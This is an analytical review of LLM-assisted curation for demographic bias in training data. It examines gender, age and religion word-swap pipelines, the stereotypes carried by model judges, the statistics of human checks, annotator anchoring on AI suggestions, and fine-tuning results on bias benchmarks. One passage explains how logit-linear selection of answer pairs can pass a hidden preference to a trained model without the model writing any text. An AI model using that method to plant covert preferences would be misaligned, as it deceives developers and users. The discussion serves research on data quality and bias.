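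They attribute the difference to how people use language. Writers have to choose a pronoun even when a person's sex has nothing to do with the subject, so "she" can often replace "he" without affecting the rest of the sentence. Writers usually mention age or religion only when it matters, and then other details in the sentence depend on it. A sentence about a Catholic bishop celebrating Mass becomes false if "Catholic" is replaced with "Hindu".

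Simple CDA's result for gender is worse than its DR suggests. Small Heap had 592,243 mentions of men among 827,704 mentions in total, a share of 71.6%. Simple CDA changed 189,667 sentences. If each change turned at least one male word into a female one, the male share fell to at most

$$\frac{592{,}243 - 189{,}667}{827{,}704} \approx 48.6\%.$$

But a DR of 0.121 means that one sex has 62.1% of the mentions, and that must be women because men have less than half. The stereotype filter removed too few sentences to change this conclusion. Simple CDA therefore replaced a male majority with a smaller female one, which DR cannot show because it measures only the size of an imbalance. The second control prevents this by fixing the number of swaps in advance.

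The correctness figures measure decisions, so leaving a sentence unchanged counts as correct if a swap would have caused an error. For age, the version with controls changed only 2% of the eligible sentences. If the 100 judged sentences were typical, only about two of them had been changed, so the 78% is very weak evidence of the quality of the swaps. A separate figure for changed sentences would show how much false or ungrammatical text the method adds to the data.

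The researchers give examples of swaps that passed the final check, and several are plainly wrong. In one, a billionaire investor who wants to split California into six states becomes a woman. The sentence appears to describe a real man's ballot proposal, but it contains none of the listed political terms. In another, a Lutheran credit union becomes a Jewish one, which may not exist.

The worst example concerns a Catholic school in Clintonville that reportedly fired a teacher after she named her female partner in her mother's obituary. The swap turns it into a Hindu school, so the new dataset accuses a Hindu institution of the firing. DR counts this as an improvement because it adds a mention of Hinduism and removes one of Christianity. Swapping group words applies whatever the sentence says to the new group, including accusations.

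The final check would need outside knowledge to catch errors like these. The model doing the check is also given only one sentence and its replacement, so it can't detect inconsistencies with the rest of the document. Once the pipeline puts the new sentence back into the original document, the investor could be "she" in one sentence and "he" in the next.

### When "natural" means "expected"

The third and fourth controls both use a model to judge whether a sentence sounds natural. This can let bias back in, because a model trained on many sentences that match a stereotype may rate such sentences as more natural.

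The prompt for choosing replacements contains an example of this problem. In "The elderly man ran a marathon", the model has to replace "elderly" with either "young" or "teenage". The prompt recommends "young" because "young man" is "most natural" with running a marathon. Both options make the runner younger, so the choice does little harm. But the explanation teaches the model to choose words based on whether people of that age are expected to run marathons.

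Another example replaces "youthful" in "She felt youthful and energetic". The prompt recommends "elderly" but warns that it creates "some semantic tension". The tension comes only from the stereotype that old people are tired, since an elderly person can be energetic. The same prompt tells the model to avoid "semantic contradictions", so a model could easily learn to treat a conflict with a stereotype as a contradiction.

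Choosing a natural phrase can also defeat the purpose of a swap. For "The young researcher presented innovative findings", the replacement for "young" recommended in the prompt is "senior", because "senior researcher" is a common professional term. The term is common because it describes a rank. A senior researcher may be 35, but the pipeline would count the new sentence as a mention of an old person.

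When the model chooses a replacement, its bias can affect which word for a group enters the text, but not whether the group is mentioned. The VALID or INVALID verdict is more powerful because it can block the swap. For this verdict, the model is prompted to judge whether the new sentence is true, the new word fits the rest of the sentence, and the result reads naturally. A model might reject "She rebuilt the gearbox" as unnatural, even though the sentence is grammatical.

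Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about men repairing things and 1,000 about men looking after children. Code changes the men to women in every sentence, and all the new sentences are correct. The model accepts 90% of the childcare sentences but only 60% of the repair sentences.

| | Repair | Childcare |
|---|---|---|
| Men, before | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women, after | 600 | 900 |
| Men, after | 400 | 100 |

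Before the swaps, half of the sentences about men described repairs. Afterwards, 80% did, and 60% of the sentences about women described childcare. The swaps increased mentions of women, but they also introduced a link between each sex and a stereotyped role. Each swap could pass a human check, because the damage came from the correct sentences that the model rejected.

Görge and colleagues did not test whether their model rejects swaps that defy stereotypes more often than swaps that fit them. Their prompt offers some protection against such a bias. Its worked examples allow a male doctor to become female but rule out a pregnant man, which points the model towards physical facts rather than social expectations. But they cover only gender, and a few examples may not override what the model learned in training.

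Researchers could run the missing test with little effort by writing grammatical sentences about roles that either sex can fill, then swapping the sex in both directions. If the model rejects changing "He rebuilt the gearbox" to "She rebuilt the gearbox" more often than the reverse, grammar cannot be the reason. The same test would work for age with sentences about marathons or new technology. For religion, the sentences would need to avoid rituals and institutions that belong to one faith.

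The pipeline also provides a random baseline for the model's word choices, because code picks 20% of the replacements at random from the same lists and the model picks the rest. If the model used "lady" far more often than chance in sentences about manners, and "woman" in sentences about work, this would show up in the existing records. However, the random choices can't reveal bias in the final check, because that check applies to them too.

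### Edit programs and deletions

Other systems also limit the model's role, but they clean text for general quality rather than for bias. *Programming Every Example* (2024) introduced ProX, in which a language model writes a small program of edits for each document and code runs it, so developers can inspect the edits as well as the finished text. Models trained on the cleaned data scored more than 2% higher on various benchmarks. When the researchers further trained existing models in a specialised field, the cleaned text significantly improved them with a twentieth of the usual number of tokens.

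The drawback is that a model has to process every document before training begins. According to *Programming Every Example*, more efficient training can outweigh this, so developers get similar results with less computing power overall. That comparison covers computing power and benchmark scores, but not whether the edits remove more text by or about some groups than others.

It is also hard to get a large model to write good edit programs for a smaller one to learn from. *RefineX* (2025) criticises ProX for relying on a few worked examples, rules of thumb and fixed thresholds, which make the training examples less reliable. RefineX first lets a strong model rewrite a document freely. Code then compares the rewrite with the original and keeps only the high-confidence deletions. A small model then learns to propose such deletions.

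RefineX thus uses free rewriting without putting the strong model's sentences into the training data. If the strong model replaces a dialect phrase with a standard one, the new phrase never reaches the corpus. But the small model may still learn to delete the kinds of text that the strong model tends to delete. If these include dialect, the small model could remove it from billions of documents, much like the quality filters that Deas and colleagues tested.

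Deletion can also change what a text claims. Removing the first four words of "Critics reject claims that old people can't learn" leaves only the stereotype that the critics reject. A rule that forbids new words would allow this edit, so a developer who cleans text only by deletion still needs to check what the remaining text means.

Selection alone can even pass on a hidden preference. Feng and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts with existing pairs of answers to a question, one preferred and one rejected. A model then calculates how much an added instruction $s$, such as one to love owls, shifts it towards the preferred answer. For a question $p$, a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$, the score is

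$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train another model to favour the preferred answers. That model can acquire the preference even though the first model wrote none of the text.

This selection is deliberate and uses pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a model deletes clutter from web pages. A more likely problem is that the model removes too much text written by particular groups. Deletion-only cleaning makes this fairly easy to investigate because the original corpus still contains every deleted passage, so a developer can collect them and check who wrote them.

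## What human checks can and cannot establish

Görge and colleagues rely on people to catch the models' mistakes, but only a few people looked at a small part of the output.

| What people labelled or checked | Who did it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed words | One member of the research team | 324 gender pairs, and up to 100 words for each age and religious group |
| Reference answers about wording (earlier study) | Two annotators, independently | 100 sentences |
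| Stereotype labels for testing the filter | Annotators, with no agreement figure reported | 134 sentences, then 150 about age |
| Word swaps | One person | 100 sentences each for gender, age and religion |

The researchers concede that their labelling of stereotypes did not directly involve the groups that the stereotypes are about.

### What a sample of 100 can show

The person who judged the swaps found 77 of 100 decisions correct for gender. Another random sample would have given a slightly different number. For a share $p$ in a sample of $n$, Wilson's 95% confidence interval is

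$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With 77 of 100 decisions correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 68% to 84%. For religion, where 46 of 100 were correct, it runs from 37% to 56%.

The human check is precise enough to show that the extra controls helped, since simple swapping got 40% for gender and 6% for religion, but it isn't precise enough to certify a dataset. Even if the reviewer had found no mistakes in 100 changed sentences, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 2,400 bad sentences among the 80,000 that the pipeline changed for gender.

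The interval also accounts only for chance in which sentences were sampled. If the reviewer was too lenient, a larger sample would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong. A second person judging the same sentences would at least have shown whether two people could apply the same standard.

### Accuracy and fairness need different samples

An accuracy check measures how often a model is wrong. A fairness check compares its error rates between groups, which takes many more labelled items.

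Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of the harmless sentences about one group and 20% of those about another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, a developer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} = 196$$

harmless sentences about each group. With 50 per group, the same test would find the gap less than a third of the time. A gap between 10% and 12% would take about 3,800 sentences per group.

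Comparing more groups requires still more sentences from each. Five religions make ten pairs, and a test that allows for ten comparisons needs about 330 sentences for each religion to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 20%. Small Heap has only 377 mentions of Buddhists.

Missed stereotypes are even harder to compare between groups, because annotators first have to find the stereotypes. If one sentence in 100 about a group contained a stereotype, they would have to read about 20,000 random sentences to find 200. The Fraunhofer test had 31 stereotypes across all groups, which was enough to compare whole methods but realistically too few to show whether the filter treats Muslims and Christians alike.

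A good overall score can also hide which way the errors go. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model judged whether machine-written texts were hateful and agreed with people on 788 of 900 (87.6%). But it called 58 texts hateful that people considered harmless, and made the opposite mistake only 19 times. The errors also depended on which model wrote the text. On texts by OPT, an older model from Meta, the judge's errors were mostly harmless texts that it flagged as hateful. On GPT-4's texts, its only mismatches were texts that people had put in neither category.

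Separate figures for each group are more informative, but when samples are small it is easy to read too much into them. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares human ratings of replies to hate speech with those of an open model, OLMo 2 32B. For coherence, the correlation was 0.49 when the hate speech targeted Black people (176 replies) and 0.23 when it targeted immigrants (135 replies). If these two groups had been chosen in advance, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But it is the largest gap among the 15 possible pairs of six groups, and chance is much more likely to produce a gap that large in at least one of 15 pairs.

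### Why annotators disagree

All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but for stereotypes and hate speech, the label partly depends on who gives it and how they are asked.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports experiments on labelling hate speech. The labels changed significantly depending on the annotator's first language and on whether the classification tasks appeared on one screen or two. Annotators also became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they went on. This drift is harmless if the statements are in random order, but if someone checks all the sentences about Jews before all those about Muslims, it creates a difference between the two groups' labels.

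*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) cites research finding that age, gender and cultural background also affect what people consider hateful. Developers usually address this by asking several people and taking the majority view, which can make the problem worse for small groups. If a developer recruits five annotators at random from a population in which 10% belong to some minority, the chance that at least three of them belong to it is less than 1%. Members of that minority may best recognise stereotypes about themselves, but they will nearly always be outvoted if the others disagree. Keeping each annotator's label and some information about the annotator at least lets a developer see when this happens.

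Some disagreement between annotators comes from the text itself. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes a test with 165 crowd workers in the United States. Two randomly drawn labels for the same text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the texts where language models agreed least than on those where they agreed most. Agreement between models and trained coders was also lower on tasks where the coders agreed less with each other. A kappa of 0.6 may therefore be poor on one question and about as good as anyone can do on another.

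### When people see the model's answer first

People usually check a model's output by looking at its answer and deciding whether to accept it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels, using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers.

The main material was 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about vaccines and the pandemic. Five people labelled each quote using a list of 20 themes. A control group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels either as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the labelling form.

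| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two rows compare the control group with the group that saw a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the human labels had moved closer to them.

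The last row shows how this could change a study's conclusions. Among the themes for people's own reasons for or against vaccination, basing decisions on data was the least common when annotators worked alone, but tied for second most common when they saw suggestions. A health department might plan quite different campaigns depending on which set of results it used.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the shift. People got about 12% of simple comprehension questions wrong, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 in the control group, although part of the extra time went to rating the suggestions. Marking the suggestions as AI-generated did not protect people from following them.

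The experiment can't show how many of the changes were mistakes. With 20 themes to remember, some people may have overlooked a label and then rightly accepted it when the model suggested it. Trained experts might also resist the model's suggestions more than crowd workers do. But whether or not the changes were mistakes, a developer can't evaluate the model against labels it has influenced.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. Participants saw a table from a company report with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the supposed AI answers themselves, so they controlled the errors. Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten tables. The analysis covers the last seven, four of which came with a wrong answer.

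How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

- They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers.
- They caught about 77% of the numbers copied from the wrong year or category.
- They caught only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

One correct answer looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants handled it correctly. This pattern is a problem for human checks on stereotype labels. A reviewer will notice an ungrammatical swap as easily as a mistyped number, but people tend to miss mistakes in applying a rule, such as the one for deciding whether "can't drive" is abstract or concrete.

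Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected an answer. They rejected fewer answers, including fewer correct ones, so accuracy hardly changed (68% with the extra work and 66% without). A cash bonus for the best performers made no difference. Neither did the quality of the first three answers, so seeing good answers early did not make people trust later ones more.

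Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation about a week before the task, the more sceptical ones missed fewer errors. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so scepticism may go along with some other trait that makes people careful. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so their results show which errors reviewers miss but not how strongly suggestions pull reviewers towards the model's answer, which Schroeder and colleagues measured.

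### Blind labelling and review

In blind labelling, people label a sample without seeing the model's answers, and researchers then compare the two sets of labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses this method. An expert labelled 320 chatbot replies using the same codebook as the model judge, and a second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. Where the experts agreed, the judge matched them in 84% to 96% of cases on every question except a four-way choice, where it matched them in 45%. Merging the four options into two raised that to 85%. Asking people whether the judge's answers looked reasonable would not have revealed the weak question.

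For some of its labels, *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) used review instead of blind labelling. Two annotators read the labels that Llama 3.3 70B had given to persuasive comments and marked the wrong ones, which were then flipped to produce the reference set. For confirmation bias, the model's kappa against this set was 0.88 for one annotator and 0.96 for the other. These figures aren't comparable with results from blind labelling, because each of the model's labels counted as correct unless an annotator marked it wrong. An annotator who accepted every label without reading it would have produced a kappa of 1.

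Some studies compromise by recording people's judgments before showing them a model's. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators decide whether a reply leaks private information, then see an AI analysis and may revise their answer. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) goes further by having graders write their own criteria and mark an answer against them before they see any automated score. Both designs let researchers benefit from the model's help and still measure its influence.

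*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows reviewers the suggested label from the start but makes them pick from the full set of options instead of clicking "approve", to stop them from accepting suggestions automatically. This may not be enough, because the annotators in the New York experiment also had to choose their own labels and still followed the suggestions.

Review is still a good way to fix individual items. It is also hard to avoid for word lists, because nobody can blindly label an open-ended list. To check for missing words, someone who knows Hinduism well could write down 50 words for Hindus before seeing the model's list. If that list had only 30 of them, it would probably be missing many others too.

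Görge and colleagues do not mention hiding the method behind each version from the person who judged the swaps. Shuffling the versions would have taken almost no effort and would have kept any hopes for the new method from influencing the verdicts.

### Testing a model against several people

With enough human labels, a developer can check whether the model is an acceptable substitute for one of the annotators. The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) does this with at least three people who label the same small sample. The developer sets one person aside, checks for each item whether the model or that person agrees better with the others, and repeats this for every person. The model wins against a person if it does better or falls short by no more than a set margin, which is allowed because people cost more. It passes if it wins against at least half of them.

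*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* applies the test to German exam answers, and models passed for 90 of 103 grading criteria. The study tried 523 combinations of prompt and settings across 15 models, so at least one was likely to fit any small set of grades. A developer who chooses the best-scoring combination this way needs fresh labels to confirm it.

The test also uses the annotators' labels as its standard, so it can't reveal a bias that they share with the model. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a variant for cases where the annotators did not all label the same items, includes simulations of this problem. When the annotators and the model had the same bias, a good enough model passed every time, as it did in simulations without the bias. When only the annotators had the bias, a good model's pass rate fell to about 90%, so a model without their bias can do slightly worse than one that shares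 it.

The Fraunhofer checks involved too few people for such a test. At most two labelled the wording, and only one checked the words and the swaps. Passing the test would not have shown that the model was fair either, because a model can be as good as the average annotator overall and much worse on sentences about one religion. Researchers would need to run the test separately for each group to detect this.

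### Correcting an estimate

A human-labelled sample can also correct a model's totals. Suppose a model flags 12% of 100,000 sentences about a group as stereotypes. People then label 500 of the 100,000 sentences, chosen at random. The model flagged 65 of those 500, and the people flagged 45. The model had 22 false alarms and missed two stereotypes.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the model's average over all the data and adds the average error from the sample:

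$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's label and $y$ the human one, both coded as 0 or 1. In the example,

$$\hat\theta = 0.12 + \frac{2 - 22}{500} = 0.08.$$

The corrected share is 8%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 9% with a margin of 2.5 points, and reducing that margin to 1.9 would take about 880 labels. So the model's labels save work even though a third of its flags are wrong. If its errors were frequent enough, the saving would disappear, but the estimate would still be right on average.

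Design-based supervised learning, by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some items are more likely to be chosen than others. It replaces each label with

$$\tilde y_i = f(x_i) + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing it, which the researchers must know. They can therefore check flagged sentences more often than unflagged ones and still get a correct total. A sample of sentences that someone found interesting won't do, because nobody knows its $\pi_i$.

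Either method would suit the Demographic Representation score, which is based on counts. People could read a random sample of the matches for each word, find out how often it refers to the intended group (for example, how often "middle" refers to middle-aged people), and correct the count. Correcting each group's count separately would also deal with errors that differ between groups, as long as the human labels are not skewed in the same way.

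The formula also makes it plain why this doesn't repair the data. In the example, each sentence had a 1 in 200 chance of being checked. A false alarm that a person caught gets the value $1 + 200 \times (0 - 1) = -199$, and a stereotype that the model missed gets $0 + 200 \times (1 - 0) = 200$. These values are nonsense as labels for a sentence. They work only in the sum, where each one stands in for about 200 sentences that nobody checked:

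$$12{,}000 + 200 \times (2 - 22) = 8{,}000.$$

The developer now knows that the model has wrongly flagged roughly 4,400 sentences but can identify only 22 of them. If the filter deletes everything else the model flagged, it will also delete the harmless sentences that no one has identified. The corrected estimate is enough for a researcher who wants to report how common stereotypes are, but someone preparing training data still has to improve the model, raise its threshold or have people read the flagged sentences.

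### How much depends on the model and the prompt

Two teams can ask the same question about the same data and get different results because they used different models or prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusion differed from the one based on human labels for about one hypothesis in three with leading models and about one in two with small models.

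Baumann and colleagues found that more accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but even very accurate ones sometimes led to them, especially where an effect was close to the threshold of significance. Human labels helped to prevent false discoveries. The statistical corrections were less useful than their theory might suggest, because they reduced false discoveries but missed more real effects. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying a few models and a few rewordings of the prompt. A developer could do the same without meaning to, by trying prompts until the dataset looks balanced.

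Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that GPT-4's success on one labelling task was a poor predictor of its success on another. They gave it the original instructions for 27 tasks from 11 datasets, which it was unlikely to have seen in training because they were stored in password-protected archives. Its median F1 was 0.71, but its precision or recall was below 0.5 on nine tasks. It scored 0.26 and 0.81 on two tasks that used the same set of political speeches. Rewriting the prompts helped only marginally.

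Pangakis and Wolken's procedure is still a good one to copy, although GPT-4 is an old model and current ones would surely score higher. They used 250 labelled texts to improve each prompt and a separate 1,000 to measure the result. Görge and colleagues, by contrast, chose their stereotype filter's threshold with the same sentences they used to evaluate it.

Small additions to a prompt can also matter. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* reports that a model's hate-speech labels vary with the personality type the prompt assigns it. A developer can roughly estimate this sensitivity by running a few equally reasonable prompts on the same sample and comparing the share of sentences about each group that each prompt removes. If one wording removes 5% of the sentences about Muslims and another removes 10%, the choice of wording affects how much text about Muslims stays in the data, and somebody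 ought to make that choice deliberately.

### Panels of models

A majority vote among several models can reduce this dependence if the models' errors are independent. For example, if three such models each get 20% of items wrong, the majority is wrong on about 10%.

Language models' errors are not independent. In the New York experiment, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, while neither model's labels scored above 0.47 against those of unaided people. Törnberg found that 19 models penalised the same dialect. A vote among models will therefore confirm an association that all of them have learned.

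A panel can widen the gap between groups while improving the overall score. Suppose three models each make independent errors on 5% of the sentences about group A. For group B, a shared bias makes all three wrong on 15% of the sentences, and each makes independent errors on 5% of the rest.

| Error rate | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5.0% | 19.3% | 12.1% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 15.6% | 8.2% |

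The vote removes nearly all the random errors but none of the shared ones. The average error rate falls by a third, but the gap between the groups grows from about 14 points to 15. Adding more models would not help, because the error rate for group B can't fall below 15%.

Models seem to share blind spots about stereotypes. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and a panel of people rated how harmful 1,580 associations between groups and traits were. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.64, and the models disagreed with each other less than the people did. On average, the models rated the associations only 0.11 points lower than the people did on a five-point scale, but the gap varied greatly by attribute. The models tended to underrate harm on the same attributes where their writing was most stereotyped, so asking a model to check its own output is least reliable for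 those attributes.

Using judge models from different companies helps expose one kind of bias, a model's preference for its own family. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to judge chatbots for manipulative behaviour. Google's Gemini was more lenient than the other two when judging whether Gemini models promoted their maker's products. The comparison exposed this because the other two judges were not rating their own company's models. All three could still share a bias about religion or age.

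*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* cites research in which combining models was not enough by itself, but pairing two with opposite biases improved the results. Finding such a pair requires knowing the direction of each model's bias, which requires human labels for each group.

Developers also use panels of models to decide which items people should review. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a system for historical documents, human judges see two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion, which reduces anchoring. This works well for errors that only one model makes. When the models make the same mistake, the judges don't see it, so people also need to label a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

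## What happens to models trained on the curated data

The Fraunhofer pipeline, which is meant to make models less biased, made its test corpus more balanced for gender. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the curated text to see whether the models became less biased too. Most of the improvement on standard bias tests also appeared when they fine-tuned on uncurated text.

### The fine-tuning experiment

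The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, making ten passes over about 18.7 million tokens. They ran this fine-tuning only for gender, although they had also curated the corpus for age and religion.

Each model tuned on curated text was compared with three others: the same model before tuning, the same model tuned on unaltered sentences that mention gender, and the same model tuned on Bartl and Leavy's gender-neutral version of the corpus.

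The most important comparison is with the model tuned on unaltered text, because fine-tuning on any text changes a model. Small Heap consists largely of news and Wikipedia, so a model tuned on it may pick up a more sober tone and make fewer offensive remarks, even if nobody has removed the stereotypes. If a study compares only the untouched model with the one tuned on curated text, that change looks like an effect of curation. According to Görge and colleagues, many earlier studies made only this comparison.

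They used four standard bias tests:

- **RedditBias** measures whether a model finds sentences from Reddit more or less surprising when they mention a disadvantaged group instead of an advantaged one. A negative score indicates bias against the disadvantaged group.
- **HONEST** has the model complete sentences about a group and counts hurtful words.
- **CrowS-Pairs** measures how often the model gives a stereotype a higher probability than an altered version of the same sentence.
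- **BBQ** asks questions that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer, and measures how far the model's answers lean towards stereotypes.

They also tested general ability with HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, and "curated" means the full pipeline with the controlled word swaps.

| Test | Ideal | Untouched | Unaltered text | Gender-neutral text | Curated text |
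|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.47 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.146 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.641 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.155 | 0.077 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.600 | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.546 |

The curated model beats the untouched one on all four bias tests. On RedditBias, its score is 3.20 points closer to zero. But this total has two parts:

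$$\underbrace{-1.55-(-4.75)}_{\text{total: }+3.20} = \underbrace{-1.16-(-4.75)}_{\text{fine-tuning: }+3.59} + \underbrace{-1.55-(-1.16)}_{\text{curation: }-0.39}$$

The gain came from fine-tuning itself, since the model tuned on unaltered text improved slightly more than the one tuned on curated text. The curated model also did worse than the unaltered-text model on CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, and only 0.003 better on HONEST.

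Three models and four bias tests give twelve comparisons. The curated model did better than the untouched model in nine of them, but better than the model tuned on unaltered text in only four. (The paper prints the same BBQ score, 0.1123, for both untouched Llama models, so one of these figures may be a copying mistake.)

Most of the differences between the fine-tuned models are too small to interpret. The CrowS-Pairs scores are consistent with a test set of 320 sentence pairs, so the gap between 0.603 and 0.625 would be seven pairs. RedditBias reports a t-value, which is the average difference between two groups divided by its standard error, and values between about −2 and 2 are compatible with no difference. By that standard, the 8B model shows a bias before fine-tuning, but none of its fine-tuned versions does. The researchers fixed the random seed and report one score for each version,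 so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated.

Fine-tuning also caused the loss of general ability. The 8B model's HellaSwag score fell from 0.600 to 0.536 with unaltered text and to 0.546 with curated text. The 1B model lost about 3.5 points with curated text and slightly less with unaltered text. Qwen's score, already low, hardly changed.

### Completing sentences about jobs

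Görge and colleagues also designed their own test, in which a model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a". Ten prompts name stereotypically female jobs and ten name stereotypically male ones. The model completes each prompt 100 times, and code counts the gendered words in the completions. The researchers calculated the Demographic Representation score (DR) separately for each set of jobs.

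Fine-tuning the 8B model on the curated data reduced DR for male-stereotyped jobs from 0.290 to 0.026. Fine-tuning on unaltered text left it at 0.304, so the improvement came from the curated data. For female-stereotyped jobs, however, DR rose from 0.211 to 0.245.

With two groups, DR is the distance of either group's share from 50%, so the scores convert directly into the share of gendered words that refer to women. The gaps in the last column were calculated before rounding.

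| Model | Training text | Female-stereotyped jobs | Male-stereotyped jobs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untouched | 71% | 21% | 50 |
| | Unaltered | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| | Curated | 74% | 47% | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Untouched | 73% | 25% | 48 |
| | Unaltered | 72% | 19% | 53 |
| | Curated | 87% | 51% | 36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Untouched | 78% | 36% | 42 |
| | Unaltered | 85% | 29% | 55 |
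| | Curated | 95% | 65% | 30 |

The curated text made every model write more about women, whatever the job. Their text about engineers and mechanics came closer to gender balance, but their text about nurses and secretaries moved further from it. The overcorrection was stronger in the smaller models. Qwen used female words 95% of the time for the female-stereotyped jobs and also used them for most of the male-stereotyped ones.

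The gap between the two sets of jobs is a better measure of the stereotype, because a general shift towards women leaves it unchanged. Curated text narrowed this gap in all three models compared with unaltered text. Some of the narrowing, particularly for Qwen, occurs because a share already near 100% has little room to rise. Still, the narrower gap is the best evidence in the experiment that the curated data weakened an association between gender and work.

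Görge and colleagues call the overcorrection in the 8B model minimal, based on a comparison with the untouched model. They recommend that others compare against a model tuned on unaltered text, and by that comparison DR for female-stereotyped jobs rose from 0.100 to 0.245. Ordinary fine-tuning had brought these jobs fairly close to balance, and curation moved them away from it again.

The shift towards women is also larger than the totals in the data would suggest. The curated corpus had a DR of 0.080 for gender and, judging by the number of swaps, men still had about 58% of the mentions. The shift may be larger because the pipeline doesn't swap words in sentences with years or political terms, so all the added mentions of women are in the remaining sentences, which may resemble the job prompts more closely.

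*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found a strong male skew in the training data of several speech translation models. The models learned this overall skew, but none of them closely matched the data on which gender went with which term. A developer who balances the total mentions of each gender therefore can't predict which gender a model will use for a particular job.

The job test covers only 20 jobs, and it doesn't count completions without a gendered word, such as "The engineer is a good listener." The researchers don't report how many completions did count.

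### Three explanations for the mixed results

Görge and colleagues first suggest that the dataset was too small to override what the models had already learned. Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 800,000 times as many as the fine-tuning set contained. But the same dataset raised the 8B model's share of female words for male-stereotyped jobs by 28 points compared with unaltered text. Its small size may limit its effect, but it can't be the only reason the standard tests showed so little change.

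Their next explanation is that the swaps went only from men to women, which added female engineers to the training data but no male nurses. Removing stereotypes doesn't help much here, since a model that already associates nurses with women won't lose that association just because 18.7 million tokens don't repeat it. This fits the job results well. The obvious test is to swap in both directions, choosing the direction by the role in the sentence, and check whether the female-stereotyped jobs also move towards balance.

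They also blame the tests, because different tests measure different things and a single bias score can hide opposite changes. An average over all 20 jobs would have hidden them here.

### Bias tests that disagree

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared bias in word embeddings with bias in the applications built on them. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held reliably for all tasks and languages.

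Some of that mismatch arose because the tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both kinds of measure. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for detecting hate speech.

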